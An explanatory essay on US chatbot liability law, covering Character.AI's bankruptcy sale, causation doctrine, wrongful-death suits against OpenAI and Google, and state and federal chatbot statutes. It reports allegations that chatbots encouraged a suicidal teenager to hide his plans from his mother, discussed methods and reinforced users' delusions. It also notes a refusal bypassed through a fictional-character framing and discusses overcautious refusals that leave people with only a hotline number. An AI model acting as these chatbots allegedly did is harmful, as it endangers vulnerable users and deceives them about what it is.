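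Negligence depends partly on what a reasonable company would have known, which makes it harder for a company to avoid a duty of care by not looking for problems. OpenAI publishes its own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it can hardly argue that suicidal users in general are unforeseeable. It can still argue that it could not foresee a particular act, as it does in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It also denies in that suit that it had a duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, which reports both arguments.

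The other argument for a higher duty is based on how a company presents its chatbot. Garcia alleged that some characters had labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist" and claimed expertise in particular treatments. Goldman thinks this is closer to gameplay than to marketing a licensed service. A depressed 14-year-old might not see it that way, even if an adult might. A company that invites people to confide in its product, and profits when they do, has a weaker argument that it is a stranger with no duty to help.

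California precedent gives chatbot companies a good argument against a duty of care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The state's Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, so people who counsel others informally do not automatically take on a therapist's legal duties. The court worried that such a duty would discourage informal counselling and keep people in need from getting it. However, the pastors were accused mainly of doing too little, while the chatbot suits also allege replies that made things worse. *Nally* helps companies much less against those claims.

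The worry about discouraging help applies to chatbots too. A company afraid of lawsuits might have its chatbot answer any mention of sadness with a phone number. Ash, for example, already avoids direct answers to nearly all very-low-risk questions about suicide. Lawsuits could push companies further in this direction because a lawyer can read a harmful reply to a jury, while a refusal that leaves someone alone is much less likely to end up in court.

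This is a good reason to define the duty carefully, but not to reject it. The law requires reasonable care, not a good outcome in every conversation. A court could ask whether the company tested long conversations as well as single messages, acted on the failures it found, and told users what the chatbot cannot do. A company that did all this should have a strong defence even if a supportive reply turned out badly. Under this standard, making a chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all would not be the company's safest legal choice.

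### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Even a plaintiff with a good case can collect damages only if the defendant can pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Lawsuits were only part of the problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media for the figures, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year and was losing $8 to $9 million a month.

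A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims generally become unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after secured lenders, the costs of the bankruptcy case and other priority debts are paid. The pause does not usually protect other defendants, so Google's role matters to claimants financially as well as legally. Any insurance the company holds may also be a more important source of compensation than its own money.

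The company has agreed to two sales. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would buy the platform for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney would pay $20 million to license some of the technology and acquire certain claims the company holds, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part of the larger bid is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That cash and Disney's payment would total about $45 million, roughly equal to five months of the company's recent losses. The bankruptcy court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

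Claimants probably could not recover from the buyer for past harm. The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, before the auction raised the price, requires a court order clearing Smirks and Pangs of liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes. Such terms are common in bankruptcy sales because buyers pay more for a business free of old lawsuits, and the extra money goes to creditors. They are hardest on people who have not yet connected an injury to the app or do not know they need to file a claim. The new owner would still be responsible for its own conduct after the sale.

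Users' conversations would move to the buyer along with the platform, and the November contract requires an order allowing this without further consent. Character Technologies makes promises in the contract about privacy and age checks, but these expire when the sale closes. Rijo reports that the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments in the contract for the period after the sale. The company says that this is not a sale to a data broker, and that users need the transfer to keep their characters and chat histories.

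Thirty-nine states and Washington, D.C., had set nine conditions for handling user data. An earlier draft of the sale contract left out all nine, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The states and the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, also wanted an independent privacy ombudsman. On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

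In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a right to collect the data. He quotes a test in which a character posing as a therapist promised to keep everything "just between you and me". A pause would protect people who believed such promises, but each month of delay could use up millions of dollars that might otherwise go to claimants. Appointing an ombudsman and limiting what the buyer may do with old chats would be a better compromise.

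The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. This protects only the minors it has identified, so the chats of a 15-year-old who passed as an adult could still be transferred. If the company deletes the identified minors' data, a family that sues later may lack the messages it needs to show what the chatbot wrote. The court could instead order the company to keep a sealed copy until the deadline for claims has passed.

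## How courts decide whether a chatbot caused a death

A plaintiff suing a chatbot company over a user's death must prove that the company was careless or its product was defective, and that this caused the death. Proving causation requires showing both factual cause, meaning that the company's conduct contributed to the death, and legal cause, meaning that the connection is close enough for the law to hold the company responsible.

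### Factual cause

Courts usually ask whether the death would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. In a chatbot case, jurors have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the chatbot had been reasonably safe, not if the person had never used one. For example, they might have to imagine that a depressed man still talked to the chatbot late at night, but that it kept urging him to call his sister.

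In California, where most of the lawsuits are, courts ask jurors whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct must have contributed more than trivially, but it need not be the only cause or the main one. This is usually no easier to prove than but-for cause, because conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The tests differ mainly when two causes were each enough to produce the harm, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Loneliness, depression and a chatbot's replies are more likely to cause a death in combination than to each be enough alone, so each may be a but-for cause.

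Both tests concern this particular death, at the time it happened. A company that hastened a death can be liable for it even if the person might have died by suicide later, though the damages may be lower. A company also cannot escape liability merely because the person was unusually vulnerable. It is responsible for the harm its conduct added, but not for an illness the person already had.

### Suicide as a superseding cause

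A superseding cause is a later event that the law treats as breaking the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide as one, because they saw it as a free and deliberate act.

One exception covers people who could not control their actions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a careless defendant can be liable for causing a mental illness that leads to an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. The defendant is not liable if the person understood the act and could have resisted the impulse. This exception fits a man with delusions better than a depressed teenager who planned his death for weeks, because planning suggests control. A psychiatrist might reply that someone can plan carefully and still be too ill to choose freely.

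*Tate* set a lower standard for causation when the defendant had meant to cause serious distress. The lawsuits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October include a claim of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, which might avoid the problem of control. But the plaintiffs would have to prove intent, which is difficult when a model wrote the messages and no employee read them.

Another exception applies to those whose job is to prevent suicide, such as psychiatric hospitals. A hospital that carelessly leaves a suicidal patient alone cannot argue that the suicide broke the causal link between its carelessness and the death, because suicide was the danger it had to prevent. Many courts now apply this reasoning more generally and ask whether suicide was one of the foreseeable risks that made the conduct careless. Under that approach, a court that found a duty to protect suicidal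 users would have little reason to treat a user's suicide as a superseding cause.

### Expert evidence

In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts separate general causation (whether something can cause this kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it did so in this person). Plaintiffs usually need expert witnesses for both, and the judge decides beforehand which opinions the jury may hear.

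Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must show that the opinion probably rests on enough facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. California judges follow a 2012 decision, *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, and exclude opinions that are speculative or unsupported by the material the expert relied on. Deciding which of two experts is more convincing is the jury's job, not the judge's.

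To show general causation, a family's expert could cite chat logs, case reports and tests in which chatbots endorsed delusions. The company would object that no population study has shown that chatbots cause psychosis or suicide. A judge could reasonably let the expert testify that a chatbot can worsen an existing delusion, but not that it can make a healthy person psychotic.

Plaintiffs may argue that they don't need statistics to show that words can push someone towards suicide. The Massachusetts courts did not require any before convicting the young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. This argument is reasonable when a chatbot encouraged suicide but weaker when it allegedly caused psychosis, because most jurors know something about persuasion but little about how psychosis begins.

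To assess specific causation, a psychiatrist typically lists the plausible causes and uses the evidence to rule them in or out. In a chatbot case, the list might include an earlier illness, drugs, lost sleep and a divorce. The psychiatrist does not have to eliminate every alternative, but a judge may exclude the testimony of an expert who ignores an obvious one, such as a change of medication the week before the death.

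Some courts also ask whether exposure at least doubles the risk. If relative risk is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among similar unexposed people, then:

share of exposed people's cases due to the exposure = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

At a relative risk of 2, the exposure caused 50 percent of the cases among exposed people, so anything higher makes it the more likely explanation for a given case. If chatbots raised the risk of psychosis by 5 percent, the share would be less than 5 percent. Chatbots could then harm thousands of people, none of whom could prove it from statistics alone. However, the formula leaves out people who would have become ill anyway, but later. A transcript can also make an individual case much stronger than the average.

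### Raine v. OpenAI

The family of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at age 16, describes his conversations with ChatGPT in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. He began using it regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely and saw life as meaningless, and in December he wrote that the possibility of suicide calmed him. His parents allege that from January the chatbot discussed methods with him, sometimes adding crisis resources.

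Between 22 March and 4 April, Adam told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts. It allegedly advised him not to confide in his mother for now. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plan and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the evidence hidden. His parents say it later offered to help him write a suicide note and discussed his preparations with him a few hours before his mother found him dead.

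The parents also cite OpenAI's own software, which they say flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, when he died. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. But the last picture he sent, which showed his preparations, scored zero for self-harm risk.

Some of these figures need checking against OpenAI's records. The parents allege that the software tracked Adam in real time, but they attribute the zero score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also run on old messages. They describe what an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed", which suggests OpenAI may never have run one.

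In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it and that people had ignored his cries for help. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI said he had looked for information about suicide elsewhere.

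OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Its terms forbid anyone under 18 to use the chatbot without a parent's consent, and forbid all users to use it for self-harm or bypass its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. No court is reported to have ruled on what caused his death.

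### What the facts in Raine would prove

If OpenAI's software did flag hundreds of messages at the time, the company could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable. But the flags do not prove that ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. His parents still have to show that a reasonable response, such as alerting them, would probably have prevented it. They also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That count would include any message urging him to call a suicide hotline, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds.

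More than 100 referrals would be good evidence that ChatGPT often directed Adam to help, and his parents' own complaint describes some of them. However, a referral does not make up for a later reply that discourages a boy from talking to his mother. Jurors would need to know when the referrals came and what ChatGPT wrote next.

Adam's suicidal thoughts probably began when he was about 11, as the complaint quotes him saying. This history gives OpenAI a plausible alternative cause. But he had lived with these thoughts for about five years, so they do not by themselves explain why he died that April. He had also told ChatGPT that he planned to die in August. If its replies brought his death forward by even a few months, they were a but-for cause. OpenAI can answer that he had already made four attempts and might well have made another that week without encouragement.

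If Adam could easily have found the same information elsewhere, ChatGPT's answers about suicide methods may have made no difference. But the availability of that information would not rebut the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his plans from his family.

Under California law, misuse generally defeats a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A teenager using ChatGPT without permission is not extraordinary, and OpenAI already had software to detect self-harm. The company's best example of misuse may be an exchange in which Adam got past a refusal by saying he was creating a fictional character. But his parents allege that ChatGPT had already suggested fiction as an acceptable reason for asking.

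The parents say that OpenAI weakened its written rules on suicide in February 2025, and that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. He was also becoming more ill during those months, which could explain the increase. The parents also allege that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him in January, before the change. The transcripts would better support their argument if they showed ChatGPT refusing a request before February and answering a similar one afterwards.

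### The two Soelberg cases

Stein-Erik Soelberg, the 56-year-old with paranoid delusions, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on 5 August 2025, according to the lawsuits. Adams's estate is suing OpenAI in state court over her death, and Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court over his suicide, in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*. Both estates allege that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that people close to him were watching him and trying to kill him.

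In the Adams case, the possible superseding cause is the son's killing of his mother. A deliberate crime often breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the harm, unless the crime was a foreseeable result of that wrong. The estate's case would be stronger if the chatbot's replies had identified the mother as one of the people plotting against her son, because violence against her would then have been easier to foresee than violence against a stranger.

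Soelberg's estate can argue that he was too ill to control what he did. But it has to explain his suicide as well as his delusions. He might have killed himself because he believed people were plotting against him, or because he had just killed his mother. In the second case, the estate also has to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the killing.

OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because it overlapped with the state case. He refused on 13 April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything. For example, a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and OpenAI may have known more about self-harm than about violence against others. His order does not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death,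 and two juries could now study the same conversations and reach different conclusions.

### Gavalas v. Google

According to a lawsuit his father filed in March 2026, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man going through a divorce, came to believe that Google's Gemini was conscious and was his wife. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the allegation that Gemini sent him, armed, to an area near Miami's airport to intercept a truck that never came. He killed himself a few days later, in early October 2025. Google says that Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline, and that its models generally do well in such conversations but "are not perfect".

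The hotline referrals may help Google less than similar ones help OpenAI in *Raine*. Adam Raine knew he was suicidal, so he could understand why ChatGPT was giving him a hotline number. Gavalas allegedly thought that dying would unite him with Gemini in another universe, so he may not have thought the hotline was meant for him. Telling him that Gemini is an AI would not correct the delusion, because he already believed it was a conscious AI.

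If the father proves that his son held these beliefs, that would also help him argue that the suicide was not a superseding cause, since his son may not have understood what death meant. Google can point to the divorce as another cause and question whether Gemini started the delusion or responded to one that already existed. Edelson, who also represents this family, says it is unclear whether Google's human reviewers ever saw the most alarming conversations.

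### Habib v. OpenAI

The family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT raised philosophical subjects unprompted and persuaded him that living meant suffering and that dying would free him. Tech Justice Law, which represents them, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes the case as one of 33 coordinated lawsuits. OpenAI's answer to the complaint does not appear to be public.

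If Mathias had never been ill, OpenAI could not point to prior illness, the alternative cause it relies on most in *Raine*. But a family can report only the problems it knew about. Depression often begins in the teens, and many teenagers hide suicidal thoughts from their parents. A new interest in whether life is worth living might be an early symptom of depression. The police finding is also limited evidence, because police mainly investigate whether anyone committed a crime and may not look for hidden depression.

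How much he used the chatbot also matters. His father speaks of "a few conversations" over three months, while his lawyer describes months of them. Adam Raine allegedly averaged 3.7 hours a day by March 2025. A few conversations could still have been harmful, but an expert would find it harder to show that they changed a healthy boy's view of life. The transcripts should at least show who first brought up death.

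### What complete transcripts can prove

A complete transcript shows what each side wrote and when. Unlike a few excerpts, it can settle whether a crisis referral came before or after a dangerous reply, and whether the chatbot introduced an idea or repeated it. OpenAI complained that Adam's parents had quoted selected parts of his chats, and it submitted the transcripts to the court under seal. In a December 2025 update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

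The user's messages are only indirect evidence of what he believed. He might have been joking, testing the chatbot, or exaggerating to get a warmer reply. Adam's claim to be creating a character shows how misleading one message can be. But if someone writes much the same thing at two in the morning for six weeks, and also gives away his possessions, jurors can be fairly confident that he meant it.

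A transcript also cannot show how a reply affected the reader. A boy might read a message ten times or close the app before it appears. His next message is a clue, but something that happened at school that day might explain it equally well. The log from one app leaves out other chatbots, conversations with friends, and whatever he decided not to type.

Experts can fill some of these gaps with a psychological autopsy, in which they interview relatives and friends and study medical records, school records and other messages. Grieving people may reinterpret what they remember, though, and relatives who are suing have a stake in the outcome. In a California wrongful-death case, the company can use the dead person's own statements against the family. Adam's message about being suicidal since he was 11 may therefore carry more weight with a jury than anything his parents remember.

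### The social media trials

Juries have considered similar evidence about social media. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had used their platforms compulsively since childhood. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million for her depression and anxiety, plus $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Good Morning America reported that Google said it would appeal.

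The jurors had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems. Newsday (2026) reported that Kaley testified her addiction had made her mental health struggles worse, not that it was their only source. The verdict suggests that a California jury can hold a technology company liable for worsening a problem that also had other causes. This is encouraging for plaintiffs like the Raines, whose son was already vulnerable.

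The jury deliberated for nine days and at one point told the judge it was having difficulty agreeing about one of the companies. Ten jurors sided with Kaley and two with the companies, according to MLex. California requires at least nine of 12 jurors to agree in a civil case.

A death case would be harder in some ways. Kaley could describe her own state of mind and answer the companies' questions, and her lawyers did not have to overcome the argument that suicide is a superseding cause. But jurors can read a chatbot's replies to the user, such as what ChatGPT wrote to Adam on the night he died, and these are more specific evidence than the design of a video feed.

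Other social media cases are less informative about causation. Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August, mentioned in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), left causation undecided. In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The court considered whether the districts could bring those claims over children's mental health, not whether social media had caused a particular child's illness.

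The next social media trials may offer better guidance on alternative causes. In September the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Violence at home could explain a teenager's depression, but hearing about it could also turn jurors against the family for reasons unrelated to the app. The same dispute is likely in *Raine*, where OpenAI says its defence includes "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and life circumstances. A judge could allow expert testimony about such facts only where there is evidence that they affected Adam, and exclude those that merely make his family look bad.

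## What laws and regulators require

Since 2025, several US states have set rules for chatbots in advance, whereas courts decide after an injury what a company should have done. The earliest rules require companies to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, and newer ones restrict what a chatbot may say to a child.

### Crisis protocols

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines by what a program can do rather than how the company sells it. The program must give human-like responses and be able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help.

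A company may offer a companion chatbot in California only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the protocol's details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

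New York's companion law took effect two months earlier, on 5 November 2025, and is narrower. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), a program counts as an AI companion only if it is designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Programs "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help are exempt. For AI companions, the Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements and a referral to a service such as 988.

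Suppose a 40-year-old man has used a general-purpose AI assistant for months to write invoices. One night he tells it that his wife has left him, and an hour later that he plans to kill himself at the weekend.

| | California (SB 243) | New York (companion law) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the assistant? | Probably | Uncertain |
| What must the company do? | Refer him to a crisis service | If covered, make reasonable efforts to detect the danger and refer him |
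| Must it tell him he is not talking to a human? | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | If covered, at the start and every three hours |
| Must it involve a human reviewer, a relative or the police? | No | No |
| Who can act if it does nothing? | He or his family could sue if the violation caused injury | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |

The definitions in the first row matter most. CalMatters (2025) reported that SB 243 applies to ChatGPT. Before the governor signed it, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it might cover ordinary virtual assistants. Using the assistant for invoices does not exempt it, because the man also uses it for other things. In New York, the company could argue that it designed and marketed the product mainly for work. It could also argue that the assistant never asks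 about feelings unprompted, but this would be harder to defend if the assistant had asked the man the next morning how he was coping. No court appears to have interpreted either definition.

Neither law clearly makes one missed message a violation, because California requires a company to maintain a protocol and New York requires reasonable efforts. If a user phrased his plan as a joke and the software missed it, the company could say it had complied with both laws. His family could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, because California's SB 243 leaves other legal duties in place.

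OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already show helplines to suicidal users, so these laws probably matter more for small companion apps that would otherwise do nothing.

One objection to crisis protocols is that companies have to monitor conversations to comply. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* raises the concern that this may mean storing sensitive information about users' mental health. SB 243 keeps personal details out of the reports companies send to the state, but it does not limit what companies keep. By contrast, the child-safety groups Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California withdrew their support for the bill over what they called industry-friendly exemptions, according to ArcaMax.

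The phrase "preventing the production of" suicide content might also lead a cautious company to stop the chatbot from discussing suicide at all, which would leave the man with only a phone number.

### Limits on AI therapy

Three states passed quite different laws in 2025 on chatbots that act as therapists. The strictest, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for paperwork and, with the patient's consent, for tasks such as analysing notes, but they may not let it talk to patients therapeutically or make treatment decisions. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

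Nevada's AB 406 mainly restricts what companies claim about their AI. A company may not represent that its AI can provide mental health care, or program it to do so, and violations can cost up to $15,000. Utah's HB 452 allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and it generally bars companies from selling health information that users share.

Because of Illinois's ban, people in the state who tried to download Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash instead saw a message urging them to write to their legislators, the Associated Press reported in September 2025. Slingshot complained that the state had banned apps like its own but not general chatbots. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is a good one, since people in Illinois can still ask ChatGPT for therapy, and no therapist oversees ChatGPT either. In Slingshot's own tests, Ash answered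 high-risk questions about suicide more cautiously than GPT-5 did.

The case for a ban is that a depressed person cannot easily judge whether a program that calls itself a therapist is any good, and that states already forbid unlicensed humans from practising. Nevada addresses much of that danger by targeting false claims that a program is a therapist. Utah relies on disclosure, which is weak protection for someone with delusions like those Gavalas allegedly had.

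### When a chatbot is a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges this mostly by the company's claims and the product's design. An app sold as a treatment for major depression is a device, but one sold for relaxation generally isn't, because Congress exempted software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. ChatGPT is not a device merely because many depressed people confide in it.

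Companies have a reason to make weaker claims about their chatbots, because the developer of a therapy chatbot can either run trials and seek FDA authorisation, or call nearly the same product "emotional support" and sell it almost immediately without doing either.

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how to assess mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not authorised any at the time. It asked the panel to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors prescribe to adults with depression, and then variations on it, such as one available without a prescription. Patients using that version might have no clinician who knew they were using it or noticed if they got worse.

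The panel's advice does not bind the FDA. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on general wellness products, which still leaves low-risk products outside its usual oversight if they make no claim to treat disease. The agency does not appear to have issued rules specific to therapy chatbots since then. Whether the FDA regulates a chatbot as a device will soon matter more in California, where a new law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children. The law exempts chatbots that are designed for that purpose and that the FDA regulates as devices.

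### California's new rules for minors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Most of its requirements begin on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the full text.

Companies will have to either determine users' ages, relying first on age data from the operating system or app store, or give every user the protections for children. By default, a child may chat for at most one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these limits. The chatbot's memory must be off by default, but a company with effective safeguards may leave it on for those aged 16 and over.

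Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious, expressing romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from telling an adult about a safety concern. The requirement also covers flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is close to a legal rule against sycophancy.

Several of these provisions correspond to what Adam's parents allege about his long hours on ChatGPT and its advice not to confide in his mother. But the law would not guarantee that his parents heard about the danger, because a company can comply without ever alerting a parent. When a company determines that a threat of suicide is credible and imminent, it must do at least one of two things: alert a parent whose account is linked, if that would not put the child at risk of serious harm, or connect the child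 directly to a crisis line.

Under a separate provision, a company that knows a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations must tell a parent, if practicable. It must also keep the relevant messages, which could decide a later lawsuit, for at least three years.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for actual harm, but emotional harm has to amount to serious distress. Independent auditors must examine companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue by 2029, and smaller companies are exempt from audits until 2032.

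SB 1119 deletes SB 243's existing protections for minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. California laws generally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement protections do not start until July 2027. Unless another statute fills the gap, children in California will have weaker legal protection in the first half of 2027 than they have now.

Business groups opposed the bill. According to the California Assembly's *SB 1119*, a committee analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce found the bill's obligations too prescriptive, and a group representing startups thought the costs would fall hardest on small companies. The audit exemption partly addresses the startup group's complaint.

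### New York's ban on "unsafe features"

New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B. From 1 January 2027, the new law, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, will ban a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards anyone under 18. According to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, a chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions or has a real relationship with the child, use flattery, or encourage secrecy.

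S9051B almost certainly covers the assistant that the 40-year-old used for invoices, although New York's 2025 law might not. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition that includes any generative AI with "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". A customer-service or research bot is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. The ban on unsafe features also applies to users whose age the company has not checked, so an adult who refuses an age check will get the version for minors. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

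According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, companies must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that does not require a government identity document, and must delete the age data afterwards. These rules address some of the privacy objections to age checks, but they do not stop teenagers from borrowing an adult's account.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the banned categories are broad or undefined. Praise, for instance, can be hard to distinguish from flattery. If a 14-year-old shows a chatbot her first poem, "this is a lovely image" might be encouragement or a violation. A company facing $25,000 per violation may make its chatbot cold to avoid liability. California's standard of reasonable measures gives companies more leeway in such cases.

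Both laws may also face a free-speech challenge. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That decision helps defend age checks and the limits on sexual content, but it is much less helpful in defending a ban on flattery, because flattery is ordinary lawful speech.

### Other states and the objection to many sets of rules

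Protzmann, in *AI Chatbot Companions*, lists seven states besides California and New York that have advanced legislation on companion chatbots: Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington. Some of the bills may protect companies more than users. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a group of similar bills. All but Georgia's include an exemption for web applications that could let Meta or Google avoid complying. The most restrictive bills also let only the attorney general enforce them, so injured users could not sue under them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products.

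Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and argues that the resulting patchwork would complicate compliance while doing little to protect children. Ambrose, who writes for a technology-policy think tank, considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The objection to a patchwork is fair for a small startup but less persuasive for OpenAI or Google, which already adapt their products to the laws of dozens of countries and could apply the strictest state's rules everywhere.

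### The GUARD Act and attempts to override state law

No federal statute yet specifically addresses chatbots and minors. The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). It has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May, according to the action log on wtfvote.us (*GUARD Act*), but the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

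The main objection is to the definition of an AI companion. Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media* notes that the committee rewrote the definition because the original was too broad, and argues that the new version is no better. Under it, a general assistant could count as a companion when a teenager types that she had a bad day, and any assistant with a name and a consistent character would qualify even without such a message. If that reading is right, a bill aimed at romantic chatbots would bar teenagers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which many of them use for homework.

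Congress is also divided over broader online-safety bills. In June the House passed a package by 267 votes to 117 without the duty of care that some senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced four rival proposals, some of which cover chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

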